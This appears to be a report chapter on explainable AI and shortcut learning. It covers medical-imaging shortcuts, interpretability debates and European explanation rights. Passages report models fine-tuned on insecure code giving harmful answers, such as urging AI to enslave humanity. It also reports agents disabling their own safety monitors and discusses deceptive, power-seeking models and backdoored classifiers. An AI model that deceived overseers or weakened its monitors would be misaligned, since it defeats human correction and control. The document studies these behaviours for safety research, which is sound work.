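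The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions, two of them wrong: a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students then saw the same pictures again with explanations from LIME, the method that the article introduced. LIME varies the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original only near that input. For a picture, this shows which patches contributed most to the answer.

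Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The cue was also easy to recognise once highlighted.

The same article describes a fault that the researchers did not introduce themselves. A public collection of online discussion posts includes one group about Christianity and one about atheism, and a classifier can often tell the two apart by author names and message headers. One such classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but on only 57.3% of religious and atheist web pages collected separately. Another version, trained after the researchers had removed many of these words, scored lower on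 the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the posts would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to repair this fault. They showed crowd workers with no training in machine learning which words had influenced the faulty classifier, and asked them to mark those that should not count. After three rounds of deleting the marked words and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. The three rounds took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total.

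### A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The project also included a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

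The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of a model that used this pattern would have deprived them of the care that kept them alive. An accuracy test on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received intensive care too.

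People recognised the fault because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, since it had trained on similar data, but nobody observed it there. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could change its single weight for asthma.

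Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate score for each fact, plus scores for a few pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or table that a doctor can inspect. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk, and an age of 86 adds about 0.35, raising the risk to roughly 14% if nothing else changes. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of logistic regression (0.843) and of random forests, a less readable method (0.846).

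The asthma pattern appeared again, and a user could correct it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, even though they had used readable models and already found one fault of this kind.

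### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The first clear warning about chest X-ray models came from a test on outside data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They labelled 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images as showing signs of pneumonia. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

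The difference between the two sources explains much of the higher figure. A rule that rates every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to be ill than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within each source, where that rule is useless, the network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

Zech and colleagues then checked whether differences in pneumonia rates were responsible. They assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the share of cases from each source varied.

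| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both sources | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal rates had the worst score at the hospitals that supplied its training data and the best one in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent with the networks using the hospital as a cue. Balancing the rates is also a remedy, at least for a cue that developers already know about.

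Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that it responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right. But cropping out the corner would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 squares on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps came from the network trained to recognise hospitals, so they show which cues were available to the pneumonia networks, but not which ones those networks used.

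A similar problem arose within one hospital, Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards than in the emergency department. A network made no errors in telling the two departments' test images apart. The researchers looked through the images to find out why, and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with light and dark reversed.

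A more extreme version appeared soon afterwards in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their images of other patients from another. Anything that differed between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system from 408 COVID-19 images gathered from publications and websites and 112,120 images from the NIH. The system lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain.

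The outside test again revealed the problem, but this time explanations helped identify the cues. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw an X-ray so that it resembled one from the opposite group. This network changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

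They tested these findings by editing images. Swapping the left-right marker in a COVID-19 image with one from another patient's image shifted the model's predictions much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, apparently because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that outside tests can miss shortcuts that work in more than one hospital. If men make up a larger share of COVID-19 patients in both the original and the outside hospital, a model can gain accuracy in both by recognising a patient's sex. They therefore recommend using explanations as well as outside tests, and collecting training images in the same way for ill and healthy patients.

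### Shortcuts in newer and shared models

Developers now often build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A shortcut in such a model can pass to every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the NIH correctly but mislabelled 40% of the negative images from the other source as COVID-19.

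The researchers used a method that shows which parts of two images lead the foundation model to treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 images, these parts were text printed on both. Splitting the results by source could also have revealed that something was wrong, but unlike the explanation, it requires knowing the sources.

In another case, Kauffmann and colleagues used an explanation to decide which test to run. A simple fault detector for factory products compared each new photograph with photographs of defect-free products. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the image, much of it irrelevant. The researchers therefore switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The detector then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%, even though the images had improved.

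More recently, *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* examined models that distinguish two common types of lung cancer in tissue images from different medical centres. The researchers trained a model with images of only one of the cancers from a particular centre, then tested it on both. Errors on the included cancer almost disappeared, but errors on the other increased at that centre. The models had evidently learned to recognise the centre and give the only diagnosis they had seen there. The researchers found the same effect in three network designs, without needing heatmaps to detect it.

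### Language models trained on insecure code

Shortcuts are easy to understand once someone has found them, but language models have also shown emergent behaviour, which is behaviour in a trained model that nobody specified or foresaw. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, reports an example. The researchers took language models that normally gave helpful and harmless answers and fine-tuned them, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for code, with answers that had security holes the user was not told about.

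The researchers then asked the models about subjects other than code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others contained dangerous advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with openly available weights.

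In two control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The effect therefore depended on the answers putting users at risk without their knowledge, not just on the flaws in the code.

The researchers found this behaviour by asking the model questions and reading its answers, without using an explanation method. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI later looked inside the model for a cause.

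While a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers, here called h. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites h as a sum of recurring patterns, or features:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Most of the a's are zero at any moment, which makes it practical to study the features one by one. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is most active. They can then "steer" the model by adding a multiple of one d to h, or subtracting it, and watch how the answers change.

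Feature number 10 pushed the original model most strongly towards harmful answers. In the text used to train GPT-4o, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. They argue that the model had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on code that harmed its users strengthened the malicious ones. Since a character affects answers on every subject, the change spread beyond code.

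This diagnosis led to a repair, because suppressing the persona features made harmful answers less common. The steering experiments are evidence for the diagnosis because they changed the suspected cause directly, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the tag from the horse pictures. A second repair, further training on a few hundred harmless examples, restored normal behaviour, but its success is not evidence for the diagnosis because developers could have tried it without knowing about the features.

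*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four models with openly available weights. Fine-tuning on harmful material strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's role as an assistant. Steering single features made normal models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models' rate of harmful answers almost back to normal.

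The weakened safety features are relevant to a disagreement about what causes the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes it as an erosion of earlier safety training, while the persona account describes it as the growth of a persona. Vetter and colleagues found signs of both. They also searched one million web documents from an open collection of training text for likely origins of the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

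Such a detailed diagnosis is not always available. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026).

### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a model can score well on a standard test for the wrong reasons. The horse classifier and the fault detector also prove that explanations can reveal such faults, including some that nobody was looking for. However, outside tests first revealed the faults in the X-ray models, and plain questioning first revealed those in the language models. In the asthma case, people inspected one model and drew a conclusion about another.

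Individual cases cannot establish how common these faults are, because a heatmap that reveals a misleading tag makes an interesting article, while heatmaps that reveal nothing usually go unpublished. Studies that examine many models give a better idea. *From Counting Cells to Reconstructing Death*, a commentary on AI in forensic pathology, cites one that covered 58 prediction tasks on tissue images. When the researchers kept each medical centre's images entirely in either the training or the test data, the AUC fell by 0.069 on average, and performance declined on 51 of the 56 tasks that had looked predictable at first.

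The commentary also cites an evaluation of 20 pathology foundation models, which found weaknesses in all of them. The medical centre could be predicted from their internal representations with an average accuracy of 88% to 98%. A diagnostic system built on any of these models could therefore use the medical centre as a shortcut, though it would not necessarily do so.

Case reports also cannot show how many faults an explanation method misses, because they include only faults that somebody has found. People who were checking heatmaps for this kind of problem missed the aeroplane padding, and the chest-pain pattern went unrecognised for about twenty years. To count misses, researchers need models whose faults they already know, and the surest way to get such models is to plant the faults themselves.

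## What programmes, laws and surveys say explanations are for

Governments and companies committed to explanations before anyone had counted how many faults explanation methods miss. DARPA began its explainable AI programme in 2017. The European Union's current data protection law, which entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions, has applied since 2018. In 2025 the head of Anthropic called for a rapid effort to understand what happens inside AI models. The three were intended to help different people in different ways.

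### DARPA's programme

The DARPA programme ran until 2021. According to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, it aimed to help end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that users should trust the systems "appropriately". By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a bad system more.

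Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, says a user should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The first resembles MYCIN's WHY command. The others concern the system's general reliability, which an explanation of a single output may not reveal. Gunning's measures of success covered users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance and how appropriate their trust in it was, with error correction marked as extra credit.

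The work had three parts. Developer teams worked on models that are easier to explain and on ways to present the explanations. A separate team, including Mueller and Hoffman, whose literature review was mentioned earlier, studied the psychology of explanation.

Some developers built models with a more readable structure, some altered deep networks to learn features people could recognise, and others treated the model as a black box and fitted a simpler one to its behaviour. They worked on two kinds of problem, explaining recommendations to an analyst and explaining an autonomous machine's actions to its operator. The programme's design assumed a trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021 by Turek, who then managed the programme, includes a chart of this trade-off, with deep learning as accurate but obscure and decision trees as readable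 but less accurate. The new techniques were supposed to improve on both. The chart is labelled "notional", so it illustrates the assumption and does not report measurements. Rudin, as we have seen, argues that for many problems there is no such trade-off.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through a study on their own, for example on a crowd-work website, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek drew these conclusions:

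- Users prefer systems that give explanations with their decisions to systems that give only decisions.
- Explanations improve people's performance only if the task is hard enough for the explanation to help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

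The third conclusion most supports the hope that explanations will help people catch errors. But Turek gave no figures for how many errors participants caught with or without explanations, so the slides do not show how large the benefit was. The last conclusion is about trust rather than performance, although Turek also credits advice with making a self-driving car safer.

The benefits differed from project to project. In one, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the classifier's answers better than they could predict the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the classifier, but it does not show that they diagnosed more patients correctly.

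In a Berkeley project, a program rather than a person used the explanations. It checked whether a network's evidence for an answer matched the evidence the network had relied on in training, and changed the answer if necessary. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A team at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using this tool outperformed the available automated systems. That result comes closest to fulfilling the promise of oversight, though the person was an investigator looking for sabotage and not a busy user.

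### Amodei's case for looking inside models

DARPA was mainly concerned with the person who uses a system's output. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is concerned with the developers of very capable models and with what those models might do.

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI models come from their opacity. Nobody designs a model's internal mechanisms, so nobody can predict all its behaviour or rule out the dangerous kinds. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Developers can test for this by talking to the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but isn't reliable. The remaining option is to examine the model's internal workings. He thinks this might also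 let developers find dangerous knowledge in the model and block jailbreaks.

Amodei adds a commercial reason. Companies do not use AI in some high-stakes settings because they cannot set limits on its errors. In others, such as mortgage lending, they cannot legally use opaque models because they must be able to explain their decisions.

According to the essay, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He feared this would be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

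Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (recurring internal patterns) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, they had found at most about 3% of the model's features. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

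As of early December 2026, the target year has not begun, so it is too soon to say that Anthropic has missed its goal. The work on emergent misalignment described in the previous section is real progress, because researchers at OpenAI found an internal cause and used it to repair the model. But they already knew about the harmful answers when they started looking, whereas Amodei's goal requires developers to find problems that nobody has noticed. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had no satisfying explanation for why two agents weakened its monitoring, which suggests that diagnosis can fail even when a problem is known. This is not direct evidence about Anthropic's methods, which may be better.

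Amodei thought the techniques were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do, so he did not want governments to require such examinations. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who works on the same kind of research at Google DeepMind, accepts that a model's behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he argues that interpretability has equally serious problems, and that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard. Models store many concepts in overlapping combinations of units, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. Finding a mechanism for deception is therefore informative, but a researcher who finds none may have missed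 it. Nobody knows how much of a model researchers would need to understand to prove that no such mechanism exists, though it might be 99% or 99.99%.

Nanda first presented his post as a refutation of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. In a later correction, he wrote that, on closer reading, Amodei's essay does not explicitly make this claim, though Nanda himself once believed it.

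He still wants developers to use interpretability, but alongside other imperfect methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought, asking many copies of a model the same question to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt the model to misbehave. Interpretability is useful here because it may fail in different cases from the other methods.

An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and they have a test that catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

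(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

Passing a second, equally good test lowers the chance to about 0.12% if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, but leaves it at 1.2% if the second test always gives the same result as the first. An additional method can therefore be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

Part of the disagreement is about how reliable a safeguard needs to be. Nanda tentatively suggests that high reliability means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems is less demanding. Nanda also allows that AI systems doing research could make breakthroughs he cannot foresee. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI objected to Nanda's reliance on reading the chain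 of thought, since future models might reason in a form that people cannot read.

Nanda has since become more pessimistic. Wiblin, introducing a later interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead" because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

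The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

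To use those rights, people need information. Under Article 15, anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same kind of information without being asked. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not create rights.

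In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in favour of an explanation. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency refused to disclose more than it already had, citing trade secrets. A federal court ruled against it in 2019, but the agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the agency should tell her. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had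 used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said it should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The agency's explanation was clear enough, but it did not seem to describe how the decision had been made. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment that the phone company received rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

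The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in a concise, easily understood form. If the actual assessment differed from what the agency had told her, it must explain the difference. In this report's terms, the Court required explanations to be faithful as well as understandable.

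The Court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people could not use either. An organisation cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complex to explain. In a case like CK's, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

A counterfactual is easy to follow, and anyone with access to the program can check it by running the program again, but it can leave out a great deal. Suppose a rule accepts applicants with at least 60 points. A woman receives 15 points for her age, 20 for her address and 20 for her sex, which makes 55. She would have received 26 points instead of 20 for an address in the next district, and a man would have received 26 instead of 20 for his sex. Either change would have raised her total to 61. The company could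 truthfully tell her only about the address, and she would not learn that she might have grounds for a discrimination complaint. The expert's list would have revealed both facts, though many applicants would struggle to read it.

The Court did not adopt that list as a minimum or hold that people must be able to verify an explanation themselves. When an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may still have to rely on the authority or court to tell her whether the explanation is true.

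### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions do not apply when a bank employee reads an AI recommendation, considers it seriously and then rejects the application. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers such cases. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems listed in Annex III to the Act, such as those for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. They also include AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

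Three of its articles bear directly on explanations. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

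Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Springlex's *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision*, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and the article applies only where European law does not already provide the same right.

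The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026, a few days before most of these duties would have begun. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| GDPR: meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
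| AI Act, Article 86: explanation to the person affected | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the duties on transparency and human oversight do not yet apply. Whether Article 86 applies is less certain. The timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, though an applicant could answer that Article 86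 identifies the systems by referring to Annex III, which already exists.

A system on the market before the postponed duties begin will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. European standards bodies were supposed to specify how developers can satisfy the Act, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Developers therefore still have no official test for whether an explanation meets the law's requirement that systems be "sufficiently transparent".

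### What people choose when explanations cost accuracy

Laws reflect what legislators think people need, but researchers can also survey people directly. The answers depend on whether the question says people would have to give something up to get an explanation. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable across a wide range of uses, regardless of how accurate it was and whether it made decisions or only advised. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and when the system distributed something scarce.

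The researchers then made participants choose between interpretability and accuracy. Participants gave priority to accuracy under the same conditions, high stakes and scarce resources, that had made them value interpretability. A survey with only the first question would have shown strong support for explanations in the cases where people were most willing to give them up.

Two citizens' juries in Britain found that the choice also depends on the field. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, brought together two groups of 18 people for five days each. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted on them in four scenarios. They favoured accuracy in the two health care scenarios, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two.

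Their reasons explain the difference. Jurors who favoured accuracy cited the effects of wrong decisions on people's lives. Those who favoured explanations said that explanations could help people learn and improve their prospects, and make bias easier to find and correct. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, whereas a stroke patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right. Thirty-six people are too few to measure public opinion, but they had much longer to consider the question than survey participants usually do.

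Survey questions of this kind also treat accuracy as known. They would have described the scanner-mark rule as 80% accurate, without mentioning that it would fail at hospital C. Someone who prefers the more accurate system in a survey has not necessarily agreed to use one whose accuracy is uncertain under new conditions.

### Why demand is not evidence that explanations work

Only some of these reasons for wanting explanations depend on explanations improving decisions. DARPA wanted users to perform their tasks better, Article 14 is meant to enable people to notice and override errors, and Amodei wants developers to find dangerous behaviour before it does harm. These three reasons hold only if explanations help people do these things, however popular explanations are.

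CK's claim is different. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, describes the purpose of an explanation as enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision. CK would have been entitled to one even if the credit agency's system were more accurate than any human assessor, and even if her challenge were bound to fail. On this view, organisations that make serious decisions about people owe them reasons, because giving reasons treats people with respect and allows the organisation to be held to account. Amodei's essay touches on the same idea when he writes that people "deserve to understand our own creations".

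Experiments on decision accuracy could not refute such a claim, but it still depends on facts. Giving someone a false explanation is disrespectful and can lead them to contest the wrong thing. If the agency had told CK that it gave her data equal weight when it had not, she could have spent months disputing a calculation that played no part in the refusal. An explanation she could not understand would have been just as useless. The right to contest therefore requires explanations to be faithful and understandable, but not to improve the average decision.

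Demand for explanations does not show that they have these qualities. Users cannot normally see inside the model, so they are likely to judge an explanation by whether it sounds plausible, and a plausible but false one would satisfy them just as well. The 200 physicians whom MYCIN's builders surveyed wanted good explanations, but their answers could not show whether explanations would help them spot the program's mistakes. Article 14 can oblige a developer to make oversight possible, but experiments are needed to show whether overseers notice more errors with an explanation than without one. In DARPA's own studies, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but their performance improved only on some tasks.

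## Tests of explanation methods on models with known faults

Before testing whether explanations help overseers catch errors, researchers can test whether the explanations are true of the model. With an ordinary trained network, nobody can check this directly. If a heatmap highlights a patient's collarbone, the network may have used the collarbone or the heatmap may be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the heatmap alone. They therefore create cases where they know the right answer. They plant a shortcut in the training data, erase what a network has learned, or give a language model a hint, and then check whether the explanation reflects what they did.

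### One attribution worked out by hand

Many feature-attribution methods use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. SHAP, the best-known of these methods, uses the formula to divide a model's output among the parts of its input.

Take a classifier that responds to the scanner mark and the lung sign from the earlier example, and gives these estimates:

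| Cues in the image | Estimated probability of illness |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Scanner mark only | 0.70 |
| Lung sign only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

For an image with both cues, the method divides the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 between them. If the mark is added first, it raises the estimate by 0.50, from 0.20 to 0.70. If it is added second, it raises the estimate by 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.80. The mark's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45. The lung sign adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.60, the full rise.

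With n cues, the value of cue j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where S runs through every group of cues that leaves out j, |S| is the number of cues in the group, and v is the model's estimate when only those cues are present. Ten cues already require 1,024 estimates, so for images the software has to approximate.

The result shows that the classifier depends three times as much on the mark as on the sign of disease. It does not show that 0.80 is the wrong answer for this patient, who may well have pneumonia, or that the mark causes anything outside the program. Even as a description of the program, 0.45 is an average of two different effects. The table shows that erasing the mark from this image would lower the estimate by 0.40.

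A developer also has to decide what "without the mark" means. Painting the corner black, blurring it, or filling it in from another X-ray may each give a different value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to unstated choices of this kind. According to the paper, the failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for, such as a causal one.

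### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, until nothing the network had learned was left.

The simplest kind of heatmap, which shows the gradient (how fast the score changes as each pixel changes), passed because it looked quite different after the researchers destroyed the network's weights. GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, also passed. But Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, did not change however much of the network the researchers destroyed. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp, failed in the same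 way.

Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. When the researchers began randomising the model's layers, the method's numbers changed almost at once, and pixels that had counted for an answer could now count against it. But the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise zeros.

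A comparison with an edge detector helps to explain these results. An edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. People who see the outline of a bird in a heatmap may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

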